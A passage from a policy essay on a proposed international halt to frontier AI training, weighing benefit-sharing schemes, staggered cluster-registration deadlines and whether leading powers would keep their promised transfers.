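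Giving countries money would spread the least AI capability, because chips would remain under control however much a country could pay. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions the Windfall Clause, under which a company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if AI makes them extraordinarily large. This would be poor compensation for a halt, which would probably prevent such profits. A levy on existing sales would raise money from the first year. If the leading firms had $100 billion in annual revenue, a 2% levy would raise $2 billion a year, almost 14 times the average yearly pledge to the ozone fund. Divided among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, that would be less than $3 each a year, so it would achieve more as a fund for electricity, networks and training.

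Offering research posts would cost even less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists several plans for joint laboratories where countries would pool money and talent. One is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI, so posts there would matter a great deal. Visiting researchers could take methods home, so the leaders would probably limit what they saw. A joint laboratory could also draw talent away from poorer members. Dennis and colleagues report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022, and they recommend creating jobs locally.

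Giving countries without frontier labs a vote on a halt would require the leaders to give up some control instead of money. Dennis and colleagues want low- and middle-income countries represented wherever governments make decisions about AI, though they do not specify voting rules for a halt. The effect would depend on what the countries voted on. If a majority could raise the training limit, countries impatient for growth might weaken the halt. Requiring a majority of the trailing countries to approve any increase would strengthen it, and would also stop the United States and China from resuming on terms that suited only them.

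Later compliance dates are dangerous or nearly harmless depending on the size of the cluster. The draft gives every member the same 120 days, but its commentary considers registering the largest clusters first, and an appendix puts the smallest in the second year. The reason is that small clusters are hard to find, yet the order would also help countries with few chips. The draft's own figures show how much training a cluster could do if it escaped inspection for a year:

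| Size of cluster | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Training possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 117 days | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

An extra year to register clusters of 100 chips would allow an owner to secretly train a model about the size of DeepSeek-V3, which is well behind the frontier. With a cluster of 10,000 chips, the owner could use 100 times as much computation in that year. A treaty could therefore give poorer countries more time to register small clusters and set up their agencies, while applying the training limit to everyone immediately. Inspectors would still have to watch for owners who split a large cluster into small ones.

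### Whether the leaders would keep their promises

These promises mean little if the leaders can break them without consequences. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which had planned around shared benefits could become more vulnerable than before if the provider withdrew them. The provider could also threaten withdrawal to extract concessions. Features that make a transfer safe for a halt also make withdrawal easier, since a company could use its ability to cut off dangerous users against a whole country.

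Whether a leader would keep paying depends on how much of its AI programme a follower could still rebuild. Suppose the follower's restraint is worth 10 a year to the leader and the promised transfers cost 4. If the leader stops paying, it saves 4, but the follower restarts as much of its programme as it can, and the leader loses that share of the 10.

| Share the follower can rebuild | Leader saves by stopping payment | Leader loses | Leader's better choice |
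|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 10 | Pay |
| 60% | 4 | 6 | Pay |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | Stop paying |
| None | 4 | 0 | Stop paying |

A halt would move followers down this table as their chips aged and their researchers found other work. Countries that never had an AI programme would start at the bottom. The draft's withdrawal terms would add to the disadvantage, because a country that left over a broken promise would first have to give up its large clusters. A halt agreement could excuse countries that had not received their payments from paperwork, much as the ozone treaty delayed proceedings against such countries, but suspending the training limit for them would bring back the danger the halt was meant to prevent.

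Reputation could change the leader's choice. If the leader also lost 5 in trust and trade by breaking its word, it would keep paying in every row. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to obey an AI treaty if they cannot switch off one another's chips. Finke adds that reputation is most valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with those that lack it, and nobody knows whether they would.

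That condition is more likely to hold during a halt than after one. During the halt, the leaders still need other countries' markets, minerals and cooperation with inspections. If one of them later built a superintelligence that made all of these unnecessary, it would lose little by breaking its promises. A promise of money or computing power next year is therefore easier to believe than a promised share of the wealth that superintelligence might create decades later. Barnett and Scher list credible benefit sharing among the open research questions.

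Leaders could make some transfers irreversible. They could put several years of payments into a fund they did not control, build power stations and networks, or publish the weights of older models. Published weights are the most dependable form of access because no one can recall them, which also makes them hard to regulate. Leaders would lose sales by publishing them, and evaluators would first have to judge the models safe even with their safeguards removed.

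The draft treaty mentions two other ways to discourage countries from leaving, though neither is in the treaty text itself. Members could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner withdrew. They could also build chips with locks that need regular approval from several parties. Together these measures could give host countries leverage over the leaders. A host that could switch off an American or Chinese data centre, but not use its chips, could punish a broken promise without gaining a dangerous capability. Washington and Beijing would have to accept that vulnerability. Countries without enough electricity to host a large data centre would still have to rely on payment in advance or on the leaders' goodwill.
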